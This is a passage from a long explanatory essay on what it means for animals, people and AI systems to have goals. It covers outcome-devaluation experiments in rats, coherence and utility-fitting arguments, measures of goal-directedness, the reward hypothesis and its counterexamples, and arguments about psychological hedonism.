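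One objection is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the movement of every particle could predict even people without mentioning goals. Dennett replied that such a being would miss real patterns in what people do, which would recur if the particles were arranged differently. This is a reasonable reply about people, but it makes a goal a pattern in behaviour, which need not correspond to any one state inside the agent. Finding out whether a goal or a habit moved the rat therefore requires a test that distinguishes two kinds of process behind similar behaviour.

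### Two criteria and a test

Psychologists who study animal learning use two criteria for goal-directed behaviour, which owe much to Anthony Dickinson. According to Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, learned behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of how the action is related to its consequences, and if the agent wants those consequences when it chooses.

The thermostat fails the first criterion. If an electrician rewires it so that the switch starts the air conditioning, it will keep flipping the switch whenever the room is cold, and the room will get colder. It has a link from temperature to switching but no representation of what switching does. Similarly, a simple heat-seeking missile with its steering reversed would keep turning away from the aeroplane. The rat might also fail the criterion, since food may only have strengthened a link between seeing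 the lever and pressing it.

Outcome devaluation tests this in three steps.

1. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenter makes the food unwanted, for instance by letting the rat eat it and then injecting lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

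Experimenters remove the lever in the second step so that the rat can't associate pressing with feeling ill. They also withhold the food in the third step, a procedure called extinction. If food arrived, its now unpleasant taste could weaken the pressing directly, even if the rat didn't know what the lever does. In extinction, devaluation can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad.

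Adams and Dickinson reported the outcome devaluation effect in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes their experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then repeatedly ate pellets and received injections that made them ill. A second group received the pellets and injections separately, so that both groups went through the same illness. The first group came to eat fewer pellets, and it also pressed the lever less than the second group in extinction, when pressing no longer produced pellets. A link between the lever and pressing would have been equally strong in both groups, so the difference is evidence that these rats were pressing for the pellets.

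Later versions give each rat two levers with different rewards. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the experimenters let rats fill up on one reward, then gave them both levers for five minutes without delivering any rewards. The rats pressed the lever for the reward they had filled up on less than the other lever, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. Because the same rat presses both levers, general tiredness or nausea can't explain the difference.

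Making an outcome more valuable can also change behaviour. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever for either plain or salty water when they did not need salt. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned salty water pressed more, even though the lever now gave nothing. A separate test of the first criterion makes food just as available without pressing as with it. A goal-directed animal then presses less, because pressing no longer gets it more food.

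### What the rat has to find out

"Wants the outcome" is less simple than it sounds. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for water, with the order reversed for half of them. The rats then had one 30-minute session in which the sequence earned sucrose solution instead. Eight rats got the lithium injection straight afterwards, and the other eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. Before the injections, the two groups had performed the second action at similar rates, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute.

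In extinction the next day, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action much less often than the others (F(1,14) = 11.9). F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and values around 1 mean no sign of a difference. For the first action, F was below 1. The immediately injected rats had apparently stopped wanting the sucrose when they were one step away from it, but not when they were two steps away.

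A second experiment explains why. This time all the rats had the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sucrose again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less than the others did, but the second action about as often. Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes drive the rats' behaviour. Close to the reward, cues associated with it trigger the action directly, much as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Further away, the rat relies on the value it learned by eating or drinking the reward, and it has to taste the sucrose again to learn that this value has changed.

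Robert Rescorla had doubted that animals need this second tasting, because in his 1992 and 1994 experiments a single pairing of the food with illness was enough to reduce lever pressing. The two sets of results may be compatible. In the earlier Cambridge experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last step.

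All this makes any devaluation test harder to interpret. A rat that keeps pressing may have a habit, as rats often do after long training, or it may be pursuing an outcome it hasn't yet learned it would dislike. A rat that stops may do so because the cues no longer attract it, without considering what the lever does. The test is still much the best of the four, but one result on one lever can't establish what kind of process produced the behaviour.

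### The triviality problem

Each of these proposals starts from a particular goal, such as the food or the aeroplane. If anything can count as a goal, every system has one.

According to coherence arguments about rational choice, an agent that avoids sure losses behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For example, suppose that someone would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. A trader could take three pennies from them and leave them with the fruit they started with. Some people in the AI safety debate inferred from these arguments that very capable AI systems will pursue goals.

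Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the post that the twitching robot comes from, objects that behaving as if one maximised a utility function is no achievement. Take any policy, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps, doing exactly what the policy does scores 10 under U, and departing from it once scores 9, so the policy maximises U. We can define such a U for the twitching robot and the thermostat, and even for the ball if we treat its rolling as a series of actions. We can also define one for the person who keeps losing pennies, by having U reward going round in circles.

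*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound but argues that it misses the connection with goals. On this view, which is close to Dennett's, what matters is whether modelling the system as a maximiser is useful. It isn't useful for the twitching robot, because we have to know the robot's whole policy before we can write down U. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals. An agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to become more consistent when it notices that it is wasting resources it could use to achieve them.

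Both replies are plausible, but both rely on something beyond the coherence arguments. Grace's agent must already care about outcomes. Evolution might make it care, and so might a developer who trains a system by scoring its results, but then evolution or training explains the goal.

A utility function could be fitted to the rat's behaviour in the same way. One that assigns higher utility to pressing before the illness and to not pressing after it would fit a goal-directed rat, and one that assigns higher utility to pressing throughout would fit a rat with a habit. Devaluation is informative only because the experimenter names the outcome in advance and assumes something about how illness affects its value.

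### One policy, three robots

A theorem about inferring what people want from what they do made it clearer how much depends on such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy π, including all the agent's biases and mistakes, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and wants to know R.

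Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function unless we know something about the planner.

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the three cases. It docks when its battery is low and cleans when its battery is full. Each of the three sets of rewards below could explain this policy.

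| | Rational robot | Contrary robot | Robot without preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low, docks | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Battery low, cleans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery full, docks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery full, cleans | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| How it chooses | Highest reward | Lowest reward | Fixed rule |

The rational robot docks when its battery is low because docking has a reward of 1 and the alternative has a reward of 0. The contrary robot has the opposite rewards and always picks the worst option, so it docks because −1 is less than 0. The third robot follows a rule to dock when the battery is low and clean when it is full, and its reward function is 0 everywhere. All three robots behave identically in every situation.

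Watching the robots for longer won't help us tell them apart, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. New experiments won't help either. If we devalued docking and the rational robot stopped going to the dock, a contrary robot could stop as well, because docking would have become better for it and it chooses what is worse for it.

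Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such pair has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But the three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic account of a human also has to specify which actions are mistakes, which makes it longer. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the rewards adds almost nothing to the length, so "she wants to be healthy and is mostly sensible" is about as simple as "she wants to be ill and is mostly perverse". These results are only partly formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language,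 and someone could design a language that favours the sensible account.

The practical stakes are high for an AI system that tries to help people by working out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever such a system does, it falls short of the best outcome under some possible reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

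### How far this resembles the is-ought gap

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem. In both cases, people often draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts they cite unless they add a premise. The premise "this robot chooses the highest reward" lets us infer the robot's rewards from its behaviour, much as "if the battery is low, the system ought to dock" lets us conclude from a low battery that the system ought to dock.

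But what an agent wants is a fact about the agent. By Russell's test, "the robot wants to dock" isn't normative, because changing the norms doesn't change whether it is true. The theorem covers only behaviour, and other facts about an agent also bear on what it wants. If an engineer opens the third robot and finds a two-line rule with no rewards and no comparison between options, that is good evidence that it has no preferences, though no such inspection could show that it ought to dock.

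Looking inside helps less with the rational robot and the contrary one. Both store and compare numbers, which we can call either rewards or costs. Engineers routinely write programs that minimise a cost, and nobody thinks those programs are perverse. It seems better to say that the two robots have the same goal under two descriptions. Dennett would probably agree, because he thinks we can't ascribe goals to a system without assuming that it is roughly rational.

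With people, the choice of description matters more. When a man who says he wants to stop smoking lights a cigarette, an observer can attribute this to a preference for smoking or to weakness of will. Brain scans and his later regret are relevant evidence, but someone has to decide to count the regret against the cigarette and not the craving in its favour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. If "what he really wants" means what would be good for him, the gap between "is" and "ought" also applies. They note that people often agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions.

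### Measuring goal-directedness

Even if every policy fits some utility function, it may fit some of them much better than we would expect by chance. MacDermott and colleagues based a measure on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is a quantitative version of Dennett's proposal. It treats a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict what the system does.

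Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, the measure considers mice of every level of competence, which choose an action with probability proportional to e^(βU). At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it goes to the cheese. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting β compared with that of pure chance:

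MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a|s)] − ln(1/n),

where π_β(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s, E is the average over what the mouse really does, and n is the number of actions.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the two actions weights of e^(ln 2) = 2 and e^(−ln 2) = 0.5, and 2 out of 2.5 is 80%. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

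MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality problem by restricting what the utility function may depend on. If the function can depend on the system's own actions, every policy that isn't random gets the maximum score, for the reason Shah gave. If it can depend only on something else, such as whether the mouse has the cheese, many policies score low. A system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

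The first experiment measured MEG in a small simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The agent earned 10 for being on the goal square, lost 10 on the cliff and lost 1 anywhere else. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%, the agent's MEG fell towards 0. In a second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal region grew from one square to several. MEG for the official goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the program instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if its goal were to reach only those.

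MEG has some of the problems it was meant to address. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, so the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. MEG also can't reliably separate final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it appears at least as directed at the second as at the first. A robot that could get a clean floor only by charging would appear at least as directed at charging as at cleaning the floor.

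The four cases we started with expose a further difficulty. Suppose the thermostat can be on or off, the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and the goal is a comfortable room. The thermostat is always in the correct state, so its MEG is 0.69, the same as that of the perfect mouse. Even the ball scores 0.69 if the slope goes down either to the left or to the right and the goal is "being lower". MEG compares the goal with random guessing, but Dennett's lectern shows that the goal should often be compared with a better explanation in terms of physics or design. The score is best read, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as the evidence that some chosen variables provide about a goal.

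Choosing the variables is especially hard for language models, AI systems that produce text. Their actions are the text, so measuring how far they are directed at their own output tells us very little. Everitt and other researchers took another approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a goal, such as building a tower from blocks whose heights the models first had to measure, and separately tested how well each model could do the parts of the task. A model that measures carefully when measuring is the whole task, but takes too few measurements when building the tower, isn't using all its abilities for the goal. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short in this way, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. The approach separates lack of effort from lack of skill, which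 neither MEG nor an ordinary benchmark does. But the experimenter chooses the goal, so a high score would show that a model pursues what it is told to pursue, not that anything matters to it otherwise.

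## Whether every goal can be written as a reward to maximise

An experimenter can give a language model its goal in plain words, but in reinforcement learning the usual way to specify a goal is to write a reward function. It therefore matters whether every goal has a matching reward function. Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that all our goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If this is true, the goals and rewards listed separately in the dilemma we started with may be the same thing.

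The reward does not have to stand for pleasure. In reporting a discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha gives the example of an athlete who puts up with pain in training to achieve something later.

People often confuse the hypothesis with a claim that Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made in "Reward is enough" (2021). Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, summarise that claim as saying that the goal of maximising reward is sufficient to explain all aspects of natural and artificial intelligence. In a conversation published by AIhub, Sutton agreed that it was "not unfair" to summarise it as saying that an agent trying to maximise reward in some general context will become generally intelligent.

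That claim is about what the pursuit of reward produces, while the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. Either could be true without the other. Agents might become intelligent by maximising some rewards even if a few unusual goals had no matching reward, and an agent might learn very little from a reward even if every goal had one. The two ideas are connected by the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if we accept both this definition and the reward hypothesis, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

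### From preferences to numbers

To check whether every goal has a matching reward, we need a definition of "goal" that doesn't mention rewards. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as a robot seeing dirt, cleaning it up, noticing that its battery is low and driving to the dock. The ranking includes lotteries because the world and the agent can both be unpredictable. One policy is better than another if, from some number of steps onwards, the agent always prefers the first policy's lottery over histories to the second's.

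Their theorem uses five axioms. Here A, B and C are any lotteries over histories.

1. Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The person who kept paying pennies to swap fruit violates this.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same alternative doesn't change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
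4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would accept no chance of death, however small, in return for a quicker taxi ride violates this.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t at the start of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t.

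The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u, which gives each history a number.

As Bowling and colleagues note, these four axioms are already enough to define a kind of reward. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward for t can be the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). The rewards over a whole history then add up to its utility, apart from a constant. But the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened before it, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

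The fifth axiom removes that dependence. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the most recent step. According to the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r, a discount γ and a utility function u that ranks lotteries by expected utility, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h, and the empty history has a utility of 0.

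For example, suppose that a robot gets 3 for cleaning, −1 for driving and 5 for docking, and that γ is 0.9 for every step. We can work out the utility of cleaning, driving and then docking by starting at the end:

- u(dock) = 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5
- u(drive, dock) = −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5
- u(clean, drive, dock) = 3 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 6.15

The same numbers illustrate the fifth axiom. Docking alone is worth 5 and cleaning alone is worth 3, a difference of 2. If the robot has to drive first, they are worth 3.5 and 1.7, a difference of 1.8, which is 0.9 times the original difference.

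A preference relation contains no numbers, so Bowling and colleagues express this through lotteries. One lottery gives the robot "drive, dock" with probability 10/19 and "clean" with probability 9/19. The other gives it "drive, clean" with probability 10/19 and "dock" with probability 9/19. The robot must be indifferent between them, and it is, because both have an expected utility of about 3.26.

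The discount can vary from step to step. If γ(t) is 1, rewards after t count in full, and if it is 0, they don't count at all, as at the end of a game. The theorem therefore covers simple totals, discounted totals and tasks that end.

### A goal that requires memory

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had found goals that no Markov reward can express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. One of the tasks is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction Bob picks.

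A smaller version of the task shows why this is impossible. Bob visits state 1 and then state 2 whatever he does, and he goes left (L) or right (R) in each. Alice accepts the policies LL and RR but not LR or RL. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards in the two states, with any discount already included in r₂. Then, with V for the total value of a policy,

V(LL) + V(RR) = r₁(L) + r₂(L) + r₁(R) + r₂(R) = V(LR) + V(RL).

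If LL and RR were each worth more than both LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible.

Abel and colleagues prove the same for the opposite task, in which Bob has to choose a different action in each state. They also checked how common such tasks are in small simulated environments, most of which had four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used an algorithm to look for a matching reward. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward. This became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

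According to Bowling and colleagues, goals of this kind violate the fifth axiom. In the small version, going left in state 2 is better than going right if Bob went left earlier, and worse if he went right earlier. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but can't create or reverse one.

If Bob can remember his first action, the problem disappears. We can then split state 2 into "state 2 after going left" and "state 2 after going right", and give Bob a reward of 1 for repeating his first action. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others showing that adding states in this way solves the example. The history-dependent reward that follows from the first four axioms would also work.

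Sutton doesn't say that the reward may depend only on the latest step, so this counterexample is more of a problem for the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning than for his hypothesis. But Abel and colleagues have practical reasons for concentrating on Markov rewards. Two actions already allow 1,024 different sequences of ten, and an agent can't learn a separate reward for each sequence when the sequences get long.

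Another of their examples is harder to fix by adding memory. Alice may care what Bob would do in a state that he never reaches. An employer may want a guard who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. An honest guard and a corrupt guard who is never tempted produce the same histories, so no reward based on what happens can favour the honest one. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, since their definition ranks policies only by the histories they produce. That is reasonable for most tasks, but we often care what other people would do in situations that never arise.

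### A limit on risk

Memory also doesn't help with some goals that limit an average. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, describes the goal of maximising one reward while other rewards restrict what the policy may do. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning.

Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible with an expected risk of at most 0.1, and would not choose to exceed this limit for any amount of food. It can forage in two places, A and B, or stay in its burrow.

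| Option | Expected food | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 |
| B | 4 | 0.05 |
| Burrow | 0 | 0 |
| 30% A, 70% burrow | 3 | 0.09 |
| 30% B, 70% burrow | 1.2 | 0.015 |

The animal prefers B to A because A is too risky. But when we mix each of them with the burrow in the same proportions, both mixtures are within the limit, and the animal prefers the one with A because it provides more food. This reversal violates independence.

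One fix is to maximise food minus a penalty for risk. If the penalty is 24 units of food per unit of risk, A is worth 10 − 24 × 0.3 = 2.8 and B is worth 4 − 24 × 0.05 = 2.8. With any smaller penalty, A is worth more and the animal takes too much risk, while with any larger one it never goes to A.

But the best policy within the limit is to go to A a fifth of the time and to B otherwise, which gives 5.2 units of food at a risk of exactly 0.1. No penalty makes this mixture better than both always going to A and always going to B, because its expected reward is an average of theirs. At a penalty of 24 all three are equal, so an animal that maximised this reward would have no reason not to go to A every time. The history-dependent reward doesn't help either, because it also requires independence.

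In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a wider class of goals, which depend on how often an agent is in each state and takes each action there. They show that these goals, which include constrained ones, can't be formulated with a reward that depends only on the state and action and never changes. Suppose, for example, that a guard should divide her time equally between two rooms. If one room has a higher fixed reward, she does best by staying there. If the rewards are equal, staying in one room all night scores as well as dividing her time.

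### Whether the axioms are fair

Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that some values might not be comparable, a problem the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed. Their examples are happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

Someone who can't rank the walk and the breakfast may not be indifferent between them, though a defender might say they are. Philosophers' standard test for indifference is to improve one option slightly. If we added a penny to the walk, an indifferent person would choose it, because it is now slightly better. But many people who can't decide between two careers still couldn't decide if one paid a penny more. They seem neither to prefer one career nor to be indifferent, which completeness doesn't allow.

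Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon raise a biological objection in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They regard an organism's final goal as persisting long enough to replicate, and they argue that evolution produces many ways of doing so that can't be ranked. There is no fact, for example, about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. Hamidi and Deacon say they aren't contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms, and their argument is a weak objection to it because the theorem is about an agent's preferences. Evolution isn't an agent with preferences, and the grasshopper doesn't have to compare its way of life with that of grass.

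Their objection to independence is better. Many bodily needs have lethal limits, so a need may work more like a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Their example of such a goal is gathering food while keeping risk within a set limit. They accept that having several needs at once is not in itself a problem for the hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and if thirst matters more in hot weather, the state can include the weather.

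This depends on what the limit applies to. In the table, it applied to expected risk, which is why mixing A with the burrow made A acceptable. A lethal body temperature is a limit on what actually happens to the animal. An ordinary reward function can give death a very low value and let the animal weigh the probability of death against food. To show that animals have goals no reward can express, we would need evidence that they follow a limit on expected risk and don't just treat death as very bad.

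Some evidence suggests that human preferences violate independence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite a paradox the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from both options in the first choice produces the second, so independence rules out this pair of preferences.

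### Irrational goals and recoded goals

One defence of the reward hypothesis is that goals like these are irrational. Suppose a random draw gives the foraging animal a 30% chance of having to choose between A and B, and otherwise it stays in its burrow. Before the draw it plans to choose A, because its overall risk is only 0.09. If the draw sends it out, the risk of A rises to 0.3 and the animal prefers B. It could have a reason to give something up beforehand to stop itself from changing its mind, which makes its planning seem confused.

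The animal could avoid this by treating the risk budget as fixed at the start and going to A as planned. But then its choice would depend on the burrow, where it could have ended up but didn't. Some philosophers think sticking to a plan like this is rational, so the argument doesn't settle whether the goal is confused.

Psychological experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others showed that people often depart from the four classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues make the more modest point that a person can have a consistent goal and still pursue it badly. People who make Allais's choices may be mistaken about what they want.

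That is possible, but the hypothesis is about all of our goals and purposes, and an irrational goal is still a goal. If an animal forages under a limit on expected risk, we have to mention that limit to explain its behaviour, whether or not the animal ought to have a better goal. The defence works for designers, who can choose to give their machines only goals that satisfy the axioms, but it works less well for explaining what people and animals do.

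The other defence is to recode the goal. This worked for always moving in the same direction, where Bob needed to remember only one action. Bowling and colleagues also apply it to an example of risk aversion, in which an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2. If it dislikes variation enough, it does better to choose the opposite of what it received, which makes its total always 1. A Markov reward can't produce this policy if the agent forgets the first number, but it can if the state includes that number.

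To account for a limit on expected risk, the history would have to include the risks the agent took as well as what happened. We could describe an outcome as "found food after taking a 30% risk" and treat it as different from "found food". But if we may always redescribe outcomes like this, no pattern of choice can violate independence, because no two lotteries ever contain exactly the same outcome. The reward hypothesis would then hold whatever the agent chose, just as a utility function can be fitted to a twitching robot, and we would learn equally little from it.

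I'd be natural to conclude from all this that the hypothesis is false.

The claim that every goal can be written as a reward to maximise holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, which form a large and useful class. It fails for some other goals, unless we recode them so freely that the claim no longer rules anything out.

### Other ways to represent goals

Researchers have recently looked for representations that can express more goals than a Markov reward can. Abel and Ho compare these representations to languages. A reward function is like a sentence whose meaning is a preference between policies. Some languages can express goals that Markov rewards can't. For example, a formula in temporal logic, which has symbols for "until" and "always", can require the robot to clean the kitchen at some point before it docks. A lexicographic goal can put safety strictly before speed, so that speed only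 breaks ties. Other researchers write goals as small programs that produce rewards.

Greater expressive power can make planning harder. Researchers like Markov rewards in large part because they let an agent compute values one step at a time, as we did by starting from the dock.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for getting rid of the reward function. Its proposed planner tracks events that satisfy a goal or a constraint, and can reuse parts of its calculations for other tasks. A forecast of these events shows whether a cleaning robot is expected to reach its dock or clean a few more rooms, which a total reward of 6.15 does not show.

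Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences. Since this definition doesn't require independence, the animal's limit on expected risk fits it without recoding. They also argue that goals shape how an agent describes the world. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all the routes there as equivalent, but if she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from the rest. Amir and colleagues call a class of equivalent distributions a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

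They present this as an alternative to the sharp division between facts and values in Western thought. They were inspired by Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we class different objects as cups because they serve the same purpose. Their proposal is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't derive a goal from a neutral description of the world, because the walker has to want coffee before the café makes a difference to her.

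### Where the preferences come from

The Markov Reward Theorem also takes an agent's preferences as given, and shows whether a Markov reward can represent them. It doesn't explain why the agent has any preferences, as we can see by applying it to systems that start without a goal.

A system that is indifferent between all histories satisfies all five axioms, because it ranks every pair as equal. The theorem therefore gives it a reward function of r(t) = 0 for every step. The twitching robot, by contrast, has no ranking for the theorem to represent. We could assign it one, but that ranking would be our description of the robot, not a cause of its movements.

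The reward numbers don't add any motivation either. If we multiplied all the robot's rewards by ten, its preferences would stay the same. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 has no meaning until we know how it combines with other rewards and which preferences the result represents.

Quite different reward functions can express the same goal. An engineer might give the robot a bonus for each step towards the dock, to help it learn. Without a penalty for moving away, it could collect bonuses forever by going back and forth. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have a particular form, in which the robot loses by moving away what it gained by approaching, with an adjustment for the discount.

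The preferences in the theorem also don't have to belong to the agent that receives the rewards. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to a designer who sends rewards to a separate learner and has preferences about what she herself observes. Abel and colleagues treat reward as a way for Alice to convey a task to Bob, and leave open what form the task takes in her mind.

So an engineer who wants a clean floor may be able to express her own goal as a reward function without any loss. But whether the robot will come to want a clean floor, the reward, or nothing at all depends on how the rewards change it during training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

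## Whether people and animals act for the sake of reward

Training can change what a robot does without making it want the reward. Philosophers have long argued about whether something similar is true of people. Psychological hedonism is the view that the only things we want for their own sake are our own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Its supporters accept that people want meals, money and healthy children, but think people want these things only because they expect pleasure from them.

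### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, published the best-known argument against psychological hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). Eating food gives us more pleasure than swallowing a stone, and Butler thought it couldn't do so unless we had an appetite for food and none for stones. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. We get pleasure from some external things only because we already wanted them and then got them.
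2. Therefore, we sometimes want the things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure.

The word "some" is necessary because a cool breeze can please someone who wasn't hoping for one. But the first step is plausible for many other pleasures. A football fan enjoys her team's victory because she wanted the team to win, and someone who didn't care would feel nothing.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. The fan's pleasure comes after her desire, but she may have expected pleasure before she formed the desire. Perhaps she started following the team because friends told her she would enjoy it. In that case she does want the team to win, but only because she expected this desire to bring her pleasure.

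Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, had tried to rule this out in 1751. He argued that we can't expect to enjoy doing a kind deed until we want to do it. Tilley replies that we can expect to enjoy something we don't yet want, for instance because it resembles things we enjoyed before.

Butler's premise still weakens a common reason for believing in hedonism. People notice that getting what they want is usually pleasant, and infer that they wanted it for the pleasure. But if the pleasure comes from fulfilling the desire, getting what they want would usually be pleasant even if they desired something other than pleasure.

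### An argument from parenthood

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson discussed hedonism again in *Unto Others* (1998). Lemos (2004) explains in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine* that they thought none of the traditional philosophical arguments against hedonism was good and offered a biological one instead.

*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) describes how Sober and Wilson compare two ways natural selection might have led parents to look after their children. Parents could have evolved a final desire for their children's welfare, or a final desire for their own pleasure, along with a tendency to enjoy childcare and believe that they would enjoy it. Sober and Wilson argue that evolution could have produced either design, since both use beliefs and desires. The two designs also need about the same energy, because wanting someone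 else to eat ice cream takes no more calories than wanting to eat it oneself. But the hedonistic design is less reliable, since a parent who stops believing that childcare is pleasant will stop caring for the child. They conclude that selection is more likely to have produced parents who care about their children for the children's sake.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that selection doesn't always produce the better design, and that the belief that childcare is pleasant might be so deeply fixed that no evidence could remove it. Hedonistic parents would then be just as reliable. Garson answers that their design still has more parts that could fail, since a mutation could stop the belief from developing, for instance, and that small differences matter over many generations.

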